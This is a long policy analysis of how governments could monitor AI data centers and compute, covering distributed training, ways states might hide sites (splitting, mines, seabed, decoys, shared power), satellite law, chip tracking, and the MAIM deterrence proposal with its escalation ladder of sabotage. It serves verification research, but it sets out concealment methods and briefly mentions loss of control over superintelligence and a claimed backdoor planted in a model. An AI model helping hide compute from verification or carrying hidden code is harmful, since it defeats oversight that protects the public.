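Even at well-documented American sites, Epoch AI sometimes can't tell who the users are or how much each has rented. The known users of Colossus 2 are SpaceXAI itself, the coding company Cursor and Anthropic, which began using the site in June 2026. A contract can change who controls a large share of a site's computing power without any change to the building.

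DeepSeek's plans show how much could depend on how the chips are used. It intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia, TechNode (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg. At about half an H100 each, they would equal about 81,000 H100e, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger. An observer who knew only the computing power might count this as capacity for another 5 × 10²⁶-operation training run. But DeepSeek wants the chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them, though it could later decide to.

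The type of chip can be a clue to how the site is used. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's question. This stage needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed, so a site full of 950PRs is more likely to be serving users than training a frontier model. But a government would need delivery records or a source inside the company to learn which chips the site has.

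### Training across several sites

Analysts have often treated the size of the largest site as a limit on the largest training run. Distributed training, in which several data centers work on one model, weakens that limit.

The main difficulty is the amount of data the sites have to exchange. In an ordinary training run, the chips regularly combine the changes to the model that each has calculated. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, one full exchange is 2 terabytes, which takes 16 seconds over a connection of one terabit per second. If the chips spent 20 seconds calculating before each exchange, they would be idle for almost half the time.

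Developers can let each site train its own copy of the model for longer before combining the results. If the sites exchanged results after every 100 steps, the chips would calculate for 2,000 seconds and wait for 16, a loss of less than 1%. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from each operation. Distance adds little delay, since a signal crosses 2,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about 10 milliseconds.

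China is building networks that might support training a large model across distant sites. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a research network connecting 40 cities and reports that computing across it can be 98% as efficient as at a single site. This is weak evidence about frontier training, because Introl is a vendor in the industry and efficient network tests don't establish that a large model would learn as well across the network.

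Distributed training could be worthwhile at less than 98% efficiency. Horinger and VNET have an estimated 204,000 H100e between them. If one developer controlled both, a combined run would outperform VNET alone at any efficiency above about 60%. At full efficiency, the two sites could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, two and a half times Horinger's total.

Distributed training makes the national total more important to an observer than the largest site. The total is harder to estimate because it includes small sites and sites nobody has found. Links between sites would be another useful clue, but optical fibre is usually underground and also carries ordinary traffic between data centers.

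### When better algorithms need less power

Computing power is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. *Power & grid demand* lists GPT-5 at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a sixth of the figure for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the later and more capable model. Under the assumptions above, Horinger could perform that many operations in 11 days.

Huawei or its customers could not necessarily produce GPT-5 in 11 days, because a developer also needs the right data and training methods, and usually runs many experiments before the final training run. GPT-5 can also use more computation to reason when it answers, so inference may use up some of the computation OpenAI saved in training. One pair of models from the same company can't establish a general rate of progress, particularly when outsiders had to estimate the figures. But the comparison does show that an observer could have correctly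 tracked the growth in training computation and still misjudged which model was better.

Algorithmic progress could have a large effect on monitoring even if it is much slower than this comparison suggests. Suppose that every year developers halve the operations needed for a given capability and computing per megawatt rises by 40%. A model that needs 100 MW of computers today would need about 36 MW after one year and 13 MW after two. If computing per megawatt didn't improve, which the forecast for Horinger's Building 6 suggests might happen with Huawei's chips, the model would still need only 25 MW after two years. Both two-year figures are well below the 100 MW at which data centers start to become hard to find.

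This applies to reaching a fixed level of capability. A developer trying to build the world's most capable model can put the same savings into a larger training run, and the growth of the largest sites suggests that companies are doing so. Visible power will therefore probably remain useful longer for judging which countries can compete at the frontier than for detecting when a country can build a model with a particular dangerous ability.

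## Hidden sites, withheld images and the rules on looking

Most owners of the data centers described so far did little to hide them, and several advertised them. A government that wanted secrecy could disguise a data center or interfere with the satellites overhead. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other, within limits, to do neither, but no such promise covers AI data centers.

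### The two promises of 1972

Both promises appear, in nearly identical wording, in Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and Article V of the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers. Each party would use its national technical means in line with generally recognized principles of international law, and the other would not interfere with means used that way, for example by jamming a satellite or blinding its camera. Neither party would use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification of the agreement.

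The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing practices for construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul. In the 1970s the United States put shelters over some missile silos while crews worked on them. The Soviet Union complained that the shelters hid the work from its satellites, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. A similar exemption for data centers would presumably cover roofs, which hide the racks at every site.

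The promises bound only the two governments and covered only the subject of each agreement, such as missile launchers, so hiding a computing center would not have violated them. The agreements also gave satellite analysts something definite to look for. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that the radar violated the ABM Treaty. The treaty restricted where such radars could stand and which way they could face, so the United States could argue that this one was a violation without proving what it was for. No agreement restricts where a state may put an AI data center.

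The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, contained both promises in Article X, and they lapsed with the treaty in February 2026. China was never a party to any of these agreements.

### The law of looking from space

A satellite can pass over a country without its permission because, under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, all states are free to use space and none may claim any part of it. A state does control the airspace above its territory, so a foreign drone needs its permission to fly there.

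In 1986 the UN General Assembly adopted principles on remote sensing, the observation of the Earth from space. They don't require the consent of the country being observed, although they say that country should be able to get the data on reasonable terms. The principles aren't binding, and they define remote sensing as work to improve land use, natural resource management and environmental protection, which leaves out spying. The better legal argument for spy satellites is that states have photographed each other from orbit for more than sixty years and have largely accepted it.

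Even without an arms control treaty, international law places some limits on interfering with satellites. The Outer Space Treaty requires a state to consult others before doing something in space that could harmfully interfere with their peaceful activities, and destroying a satellite could violate the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. The law is less clear on dazzling a satellite's camera for a few minutes as it passes.

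No comparable rule restricts what a state may conceal on its own territory. China may legally build a data center inside a mountain, even though the United States may legally photograph the site by satellite.

### Splitting one large site into many

The simplest way to make computing power harder to find is to spread it out. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how detection weakens as sites shrink, assuming that nobody is actively hiding them:

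| Computing power (H100e) | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Chance of recognition from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Hard to distinguish |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | No distinguishing feature |

The limit of about 10 MW comes from a single open study of a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings as data centers. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample. The sample included only four below 10 MW, and the program missed them all. The largest of those was 3.2 MW, so the results don't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW recognition starts to fail.

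The program also had a narrower task than a government searching a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would look unusual, since only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have them. But the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so even 3% of the smaller ones is well over 100,000. Analysts would need other features to narrow the list, such as tall towers on the ground, since most small buildings have compact units on the roof.

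A builder could split a cluster into pieces small enough to fall below the limit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider 100,000 H100 chips divided among 20 sites, which could work together through distributed training. Each site would hold 5,000 chips and draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes use. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide each of these sites. They don't estimate the extra cost, but point out that a state determined to break an agreement could afford even a 30% increase.

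This argument leaves out a disadvantage of splitting, which is that each added site is another one that could be found. If each site had a 95% chance of staying hidden, and the chances were independent, all 20 would stay hidden only 36% of the time. An observer who found one would still have to find the rest, but might be able to trace them through a shared builder, chip supplier or design.

Sites between 10 and 100 MW are large enough to recognize, though many are missing from Epoch AI's map. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. This is probably an undercount, especially for China. An intelligence agency could check a list that long one site at a time. It would have more trouble finding unlisted sites, including any that lack visible cooling units, as Amazon's standard buildings do.

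### Factories, mines and the seabed

Reusing an industrial building can save money as well as hide a data center. xAI put its first Colossus data center in an old appliance factory in Memphis and had it running within months. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge that the easiest way to hide a data center is to disguise it as an ordinary industrial building, because trucks and workers come and go at any factory. They add that, once complete, such a site may be easier to detect than an underwater one. At Colossus, the gas turbines and cooling equipment outside revealed much more than the building did.

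Reusing an existing building can hide a facility that needs little power. In the 19 months after it expelled international inspectors, North Korea installed about 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium in an existing building at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. No public analyst had identified the plant before North Korea showed it to visiting Americans in November 2010. A large data center would be harder to hide this way, because it needs far more electricity than a hall of centrifuges and has to get rid of the heat.

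Putting a data center underground hides it, but digging the hall is slow and produces a lot of rock. At Microsoft's Fairwater site, each megawatt of IT power takes up roughly 100 square metres of floor. Digging a 100 MW hall with the same density and a height of 8 metres would remove 80,000 cubic metres of solid rock, not counting access tunnels. Rock takes up about 50% more space once broken, so removing it would take about 8,000 truckloads of 15 cubic metres each. Using an old mine avoids most of the digging. The Lefdal mine in Norway already houses a commercial data center cooled with fjord water, so the approach is practical.

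An underground data center still has to release its heat outside. Cooling a 100 MW site with air would take 8,300 cubic metres of air a second. If that air left the shafts at 10 metres a second, the openings would have to total 830 square metres, which would be hard to explain at a disused mine. Water cooling needs much smaller openings, but warm water discharged into a river may be visible in thermal images.

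Governments have found at least one important underground site before it began operating. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, more than two years before enrichment began there. The case doesn't show how often such searches succeed, since nobody can count the sites that stayed secret.

The seabed is a less likely hiding place. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s and their supporting equipment would need 150 to 200 MW. The Chinese company Highlander runs a partly submerged data center off Shanghai that was using 2.3 MW in May 2026. Power and cooling would be manageable at the larger scale, and in most open coastal water the waste heat would be hard to distinguish from the sea's natural temperature variation. Repairs are the main difficulty. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model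 on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Many common repairs involve unplugging or cleaning cables by hand, which nobody can do in a sealed capsule.

Construction at sea would also attract attention. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and ships normally broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would choose the seabed only if it cared about secrecy far more than cost, and that underground or disguised sites would still be easier.

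### Shared power and empty shells

A data center can hide its electricity use by sharing a supply with something else. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that data centers use power steadily day and night, but so do bitcoin mines, some factories and large refrigerated buildings. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10.3 GW, an average of 75 MW each. A mine would be plausible cover in Texas but poor cover in China, which banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021.

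Sharing a factory's power supply is easy if the supply has spare capacity. If not, the builder has to generate more power or give up some of the factory's production. An aluminium smelter uses around 14 megawatt-hours for each tonne of metal, so diverting 100 MW from one would cut output by about 60,000 tonnes a year. A foreign government might notice the drop in shipments of metal or raw material. Scher and Thiergart point to naval reactors as another possible source. The United States has at least 100, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts. Using them for computing would probably require keeping warships in port or building more reactors, and either would be expensive.

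A state could also mislead observers with empty buildings. Most of the cost of an AI data center is in its chips, so a shell with a substation and a few rows of chillers would be relatively cheap. Such a decoy could make a country look stronger than it is, or draw analysts away from a real site. Spinning fans and warm transformers wouldn't rule out a decoy, because a builder could run the fans without any chips or pay to run electric heaters in the halls, but delivery records would be harder to fake.

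An empty building is not necessarily a decoy. Building 4 at Huawei's Horinger campus, for example, was not one, though it stood nearly complete for over a year.

### Computing in orbit

American and Chinese companies plan to put AI data centers in orbit, mainly to get more energy. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from the University of Virginia, presents them as a way to use near-continuous solar power when AI's electricity demand outgrows grids on the ground. According to The Business Times' *China plans space‑based AI data centres, challenging Musk’s SpaceX ambitions* (2026), a Reuters report from January, Elon Musk said SpaceX would launch solar-powered AI satellites within two to three years. China's main state space contractor promised "gigawatt-class" computing infrastructure in space within five years. At the time, China hadn't successfully tested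 a reusable rocket, which would make launches much cheaper.

The methods used for buildings would not work on data centers in orbit, since a satellite has no substation, chillers or parked cars. But satellites are hard to hide, because other countries can detect launches and track objects in orbit with radar and telescopes. An observer who could measure a satellite's solar panels could also put an upper limit on the power available for computing. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that convert a fifth of it would have to cover around 0.37 square kilometres to supply 100 MW.

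This limit reveals little about how the power is used. A company could put AI chips on communications satellites that already need large panels, or spread 100 MW over a thousand satellites. Under a 1975 convention, states register with the United Nations each object they launch and its general function, but an entry such as "communications" wouldn't reveal that a satellite carried AI chips. An observer would again need information from the companies that made or bought the chips.

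### Following the chips and the workers

All of these methods depend on getting chips without another government noticing. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend prioritizing chip tracking over searching for secret data centers, though they would do both. Fewer than 20 factories produce the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that three companies make the high-speed memory these chips use, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

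Tracking chips is much less reliable when they are made inside the country under observation. A covert site of 100,000 H100e would take 11% of the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. An outside estimate of a year's production could easily be off by more than that, so observers might not notice the missing chips. The United States can track American companies' sales more closely, but smuggling creates gaps there too.

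People may reveal what satellite images can't show. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence work among six main ways to check compliance with rules on AI, and treats satellite images as a less robust supplement. It cautions that whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

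Keeping a site secret depends heavily on the loyalty of the people who know about it. Suppose 3,000 people know, roughly the number who worked at Stargate Abilene in July 2025, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of revealing the site to a foreign government. The chance of at least one leak is about 26% in the first year and 59% over three years. If each person's chance is ten times lower, the three-year figure falls to 9%. Nobody has measured the true rate for a project like this. A government can also lower the risk by telling electricians and builders that they are working on something else, although it would have more trouble misleading the engineers who run the chips.

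Geophysical sensing measures vibrations, sounds and magnetic fields. Nearby instruments might detect tunnelling or the hum of large transformers, which vibrate at twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that a sensor would have to be within about 5 to 20 km of an underwater site to detect this hum, which would usually put the sensor inside the other country's territorial waters. Wind farms, ships and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so the hum alone wouldn't identify a data center. The same problem would arise on land, where transformers are common. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellite surveillance and only one includes geophysical sensing.

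### Estimates of how much a state could hide

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that when a state is actively hiding its sites, observers can't rule out covert ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although the larger ones would be hard to hide. They also use sales data to estimate the maximum number of chips that could be unaccounted for. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the remaining 4.5 million are also traceable, which would leave on the order of a million. If each of those were equivalent to an H100, together they would match the computing power of Stargate Abilene. This is a rough upper limit on the size of a single hidden cluster, and there is no evidence that one that large exists.

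Their analysis includes no estimate of how likely a covert site is to be found or how long finding it would take. They also acknowledge that they studied active concealment only briefly and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't reflect.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published Plan A, a scenario for an international slowdown in AI development. As part of the plan, the group estimates that if China began a competent effort to divert chips one year before a deal, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The range is an 80% interval and assumes that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. A comment under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the estimate.

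Extending Epoch AI's 15.7 GW of mapped IT power to the whole world, at 1,000 H100e per megawatt, gives a total of about 34 million H100e. The range would then be 34,000 to 480,000 H100e, with the upper end six times Horinger's estimated computing power. The scenario is set later, when the world has many more chips, and the comment gives the group's median estimate as 1.5 million H100e.

According to a reply in the same discussion, the 1.5 million figure doesn't account for detection. It is therefore an estimate of how many chips China could set aside, not how long it could use them in secret. The post says that the team's intuitions about covert projects differed and that substantial uncertainty remains. The range is best read as an informed judgment about a particular plan. It doesn't apply to today's world, in which no agreement exists and China doesn't have to account for its chips.

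### Images withheld during the Iran war

The American and Israeli war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, showed how quickly the public can lose access to satellite images. Around the start of the war, MizarVision, a Chinese company that uses AI to label satellite images, published pictures of American fighter jets in Israel and of tanker and early-warning aircraft in Saudi Arabia. In April the Trump administration asked American companies to voluntarily withhold images of the Middle East, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*. Planet Labs then restricted access to its images and backdated the restriction to 9 March.

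Chinese companies kept publishing satellite images. *How Chinese satellites have boosted Iran's war effort*, an Economist article in the Hindustan Times, describes social media full of Chinese images while journalists and researchers lost access to American ones. A congressional committee believed that MizarVision's pictures had probably come from Airbus, a European company, rather than from Chinese satellites. If so, the request to American companies left out a Western supplier as well as the Chinese ones.

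On 8 May the State Department imposed sanctions on MizarVision, The Earth Eye and Chang Guang Satellite Technology, saying their images or analysis had enabled Iranian strikes on American forces. The Defense Intelligence Agency had assessed that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were using such material to plan attacks, IBTimes UK reports, citing ABC News. Iran hit several of the bases in MizarVision's posts, but this doesn't show how much the posts helped, because Iran also had other sources. A Financial Times investigation cited by The Wire China found that The Earth Eye had sold the Revolutionary Guards a satellite for $36 million in 2024.

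The sanctions may not change much. The United States had already sanctioned Chang Guang in 2023 over images supplied to Russian forces, and later accused it of supplying images to the Houthis in Yemen. MizarVision put its sanctions notice in a job advertisement, and Spacety, another sanctioned company, raised $190 million in April 2026.

Washington asked its own companies not to share pictures, and every government's satellites kept working, so this was not interference with national technical means as the 1972 US-Soviet arms control agreements used the term. A renewed promise of non-interference would therefore not have protected the researchers who lost their supply of images.

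The United States can withhold images in several ways. Its licences for satellite companies let it restrict what they collect or sell on national security grounds, a power known as "shutter control". During the 2001 war in Afghanistan, it bought exclusive rights to the sharpest commercial images. Ulrich and colleagues warned that the government's contracts with image companies can also limit what outside groups may publish.

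Competition from abroad has weakened these controls before. A 1996 law stopped American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those foreign companies sold. Regulators set the limit at 2 metres per pixel, but lowered it to 40 centimetres in 2020 because foreign companies were already selling sharper images.

Public monitoring of AI data centers is most at risk. In the spring of 2026, American companies might have refused to provide an analyst with sharp new images of Khazna's site in Ajman. Europe's free Sentinel-2 images could still have shown the roof being built, but not the chillers.

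### The American and Chinese fleets

China has the second-largest fleet of imaging satellites, after America, but published counts differ. The Economist reports more than 640 remote-sensing satellites, including those that use radar and radio waves, with over 120 of the total launched in 2025. The Wire China reports more than 400 Earth observation satellites. The counts may differ partly because they include different types of satellites.

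Chinese satellite imagery has improved quickly. In 2011, a pixel from China's most advanced imaging satellite covered 100 square metres, about the same as Sentinel-2 today. The state-owned company Siwei now sells pictures as sharp as those of Vantor, a leading American supplier. Chang Guang, in which the Chinese government owns a 28% stake, runs the Jilin-1 fleet of more than 100 satellites and aims for 300 by 2027. Its eventual goal is to photograph any place on Earth every ten minutes.

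Such frequent images would help little in measuring a data center's capacity, because chillers don't move. They would be more useful for detecting brief events, such as a delivery of racks or a shutdown. They would also make it harder for a builder to move equipment outdoors only when no satellite is overhead. Jilin-1 can also record video, which might show directly whether large fans are turning, if the picture is sharp enough.

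China also has a military satellite in a much higher orbit. Launched in 2023, it probably takes images with 2.5-metre pixels from 36,000 km up, The Wire China reports, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies. At that height a satellite can stay above the same part of the Earth and watch it continuously. This one covers the Indo-Pacific, so it could follow construction in Malaysia but not in Texas.

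These comparisons cover satellites that companies advertise or outsiders have identified. The best American spy satellites are secret, so the public record can't show which government sees more. It does show that China can photograph American data centers in detail without buying American images.

Outside researchers who lose access to American satellite images would find Chinese commercial ones a poor replacement. Some Western researchers told The Economist that they were wary of paying companies with possible ties to China's armed forces, and others said their requests went unanswered. Mike Dahm, a former American naval intelligence officer, is confident that Chinese companies do nothing the Communist Party doesn't want. They would therefore be unlikely to supply pictures of a secret Chinese data center.

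### What American permits give away

The larger inequality is in public documents. An analyst in Beijing can read Google's cooling permit for Omaha, Oracle's statements about Abilene and SpaceX's filing on Colossus 2, while an American analyst has few such documents for Horinger. China can therefore estimate American computing power more accurately than the United States can estimate China's, even if their satellites are equally good.

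Chinese local governments publish some construction notices and electricity statistics, and American records don't always reveal who rents the chips, so the difference is one of degree. But Chinese officials can stop publishing without breaking any promise. Even the 1972 clauses would not have prevented this, because they banned deliberate concealment but didn't require either side to publish anything.

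The United States could reduce the inequality by keeping more of its own records secret, but those records have other uses. Residents of Memphis, for example, could object to xAI's extra gas turbines partly because the permit process was public.

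## What monitoring must deliver for mutual assured AI malfunction to work

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) for a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. Governments would have to decide whether to sabotage a rival's AI project, and they would need much better evidence for that than an investor needs to judge whether a building will open late.

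### The logic of MAIM

They are concerned about a bid to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had such a system might develop weapons that overwhelmed every rival. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. Either way, rivals would have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore present MAIM as the situation states are in by default, without any treaty, and recommend ways to make it more stable.

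The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, however, a state attacks before its rival's project succeeds rather than retaliating after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development.

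States would respond in steps, known as an escalation ladder. They would start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, such as an insider or a hacker degrading a training run. If that failed, they could turn to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally threats against assets unrelated to AI. At each step the rival would have a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a very large project to be "easily observed by satellite", but they also want spies to follow the work of a rival's AI scientists. They want states to learn to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data center that only serves consumers. They also argue that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. They cite the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent, under which members let each other fly unarmed observation aircraft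 over their territory.

### Five tasks for an outside observer

David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) tests the proposal against deterrence theory and lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers the threatened response. The rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The other four are the deterring state's capability, its will, the severity of the harm it can inflict, and the rival's sensitivity to harm.

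For MAIM, these conditions imply five tasks for monitoring. Satellite images and energy data are much more useful for a new site than for a new project at an existing one:

| Task | New site under construction | New project at a working site |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a bid for dominance | Large sites are usually visible | Nothing outside need change |
| Distinguish it from ordinary AI work | Images show capacity, not purpose | Same problem, with no new building as a clue |
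| Leave time to act | Often a year or more | Possibly none |
| Locate what to disable | Power and cooling are visible | The site is known, but perhaps not which chips matter |
| Make the rival aware of the monitoring | A government can publish an image | Proof may expose a spy |

### What an intelligence recursion looks like from outside

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development entirely on their own. They distinguish this from current research, in which AI assists people. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research.

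Such a fleet could be too small to notice. If 10,000 AI researchers each needed one H100 to run, together they would use about 1% of Stargate Abilene's computing power. Their experiments would need far more, but so did the experiments of the people they replaced, which probably ran on the same chips. The site's heat and electricity use could therefore be the same before and after the rival crossed the red line.

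In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues more broadly that chips, computing power and data centers are unreliable measures of progress toward superintelligence, because new algorithms, new architectures and more efficient learning from data could matter as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials in Washington. DeepSeek released its model publicly, but a developer could keep a similar advance secret, and satellites would not help find it.

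Arnold also points out that an observer would have to follow many organizations, including at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, some with several sites. The American labs' poor security helps Chinese spies, but Chinese firms are probably harder to infiltrate because of their close ties to their government.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a good reply to the charge that MAIM creates the problem. But MAIM also requires states to recognize the right moment to act, and the reply leaves open how they would. Hendrycks and Khoja add that inspections and talks would reduce mistakes, which is plausible, but both need the rival's agreement.

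They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure, and no rival seems willing to test where that threshold lies. Delaney similarly argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that NATO countries don't specify exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before they shoot it down, yet the uncertainty still restrains Russia.

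In both examples, the victim would know that its power grid had failed or that a foreign jet had entered its airspace. A government might not know that a recursion had begun in a distant building. Ambiguity can make a rival more cautious about approaching a red line, but it doesn't help an observer tell whether the rival has crossed it.

### A red line that satellites could monitor

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits in exchange for a line that states could monitor in practice.

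An earlier line would also solve a circular problem in the original proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage. Abecassis objects that a state can't make an effective threat about a line it can't monitor, and monitoring this line requires the inspections. A limit on data centers would avoid the problem because satellites can observe construction without the rival's consent. Hendrycks and Khoja are also open to earlier lines, but they see inspections and other transparency measures as the way to support them.

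Even a limit on data centers would be hard to enforce precisely. Suppose the limit were 1 GW of IT power at a single site. With Epoch AI's usual margin of error, four out of five estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If errors are equally likely in both directions, an observer would need an estimate of at least 1.4 GW to be 90% sure that a site had crossed the limit. Even Colossus 2, at 1,246 MW, would not clearly be over it.

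A rival could also expand so gradually that no single step seemed worth attacking over. Abecassis and Delaney both call this "salami slicing". At Abilene, each new building adds 103 MW, and an observer who had tolerated seven buildings would find it hard to justify an attack over the eighth. The limit would come late, since Epoch AI estimates that two American sites already exceed 1 GW.

### Warning from construction and from a training run

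Construction usually gives an observer plenty of warning. The first building at Abilene started operating about 16 months after land clearing began, and the first at Huawei's Horinger campus after 20 months. The useful warning is shorter, because a cleared field could become a warehouse, and builders install the cooling units that help distinguish a data center late in construction. Converted buildings, such as the first Colossus site, can be ready within months. But a state that regularly photographed its rival's territory would probably have time to discuss most of the largest projects before they opened.

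This is warning of new capacity, and it runs out when the site opens. After that, the owner can start a decisive training run without building anything. Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If Colossus 2 achieved 40% of its peak speed, it could perform the same number in:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.475 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40) ≈ 428,000 seconds, or 5 days

A run ten times as large would take about 50 days. Daily photographs of the site could show the same fans turning as during the smaller run.

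The available time therefore depends on how quickly a recursion would produce superintelligence. Arnold worries about a fast takeoff, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described as lasting minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years, which Delaney thinks would probably give China time to notice and respond to an American project. These figures come from theory and forecasts because nobody has observed a recursion.

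Suppose a spy inside the project reports every four weeks. Analysts take two weeks to check a report, leaders take two weeks to decide, and hackers who already have access need two more to act. The response could then take up to ten weeks, which would be fast enough for a recursion lasting six months but far too slow for one lasting three weeks. More frequent satellite images wouldn't speed up the response, because the first step depends on the spy.

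Michael Mazarr raises a related problem in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restating objections from an earlier paper he wrote with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. If a state can reach superintelligence before anyone attacks, it can use the new system to prevent the attack, so the threat of attack would give it a reason to hurry.

### Locating what to disable

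Outside monitoring is most useful for choosing physical targets. A data center can't move, and the cooling units and substations that analysts use to measure it are also its weak points. Damage to either can shut down a site even if the servers survive, according to Mint's *Decoded*. Hendrycks and colleagues favor building data centers in remote areas, where an attack would endanger fewer people. Remote sites would also be easier to recognize from above.

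Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit them all. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's table, all American, have 28% of the table's IT power. The table covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, so destroying all five would remove roughly 13% of the world total. That would badly disrupt the companies that use those sites, but a government determined to continue could move the work elsewhere.

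Satellite images are much less useful for the earlier steps on the ladder, because hackers need to know a site's networks and software, and an insider needs access to the training run. Abecassis doubts that such sabotage would do more than slow a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A developer whose training run was damaged could go back to an earlier saved copy. In policy exercises Abecassis observed, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. He acknowledges that the sample is small.

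Delaney is more optimistic about sabotage, because AI computing is still concentrated in relatively few places and would take time and money to protect. He adds that China could claim to have put hidden code into an American model, whether or not it had. The United States might then not trust the model with military work.

### Making the rival aware

Monitoring deters a rival's project only if the rival expects someone to notice the project. A government can show that it is watching by publishing commercial satellite images, which are now sharp enough to show cooling equipment and reveal little about its secret satellites.

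Evidence of a recursion would more likely come from an insider or a hacked computer. If a government published that evidence, the rival could find and cut off the source. The government could easily prove that a data center exists, which the rival might not even deny, but it would have trouble proving that the rival was running a recursion there.

Spying on a lab may also look like an attempt to catch up. Arnold warns that the methods a state needs to monitor its rival's progress could also be used to steal the rival's research. He expects states to respond with more secrecy, and with disinformation that makes their progress look slower than it is. An observer might then see a large data center but receive convincing false evidence that it was being used for something harmless.

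Covert sabotage sends an even less clear message. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that states might not know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it can't identify the saboteur. This makes sense if the state expects its project to fail. But they also say that early attacks can show a rival which line it has crossed. A developer that doesn't know who damaged its training run, or thinks the damage was an accident, can't learn which line it crossed from the attack.

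### False alarms and missed signals

Arnold describes two ways a government could misread its rival. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that the country was racing toward superintelligence, when it was actually preparing a nationwide cloud service. Or it might miss an important new model architecture and fail to act.

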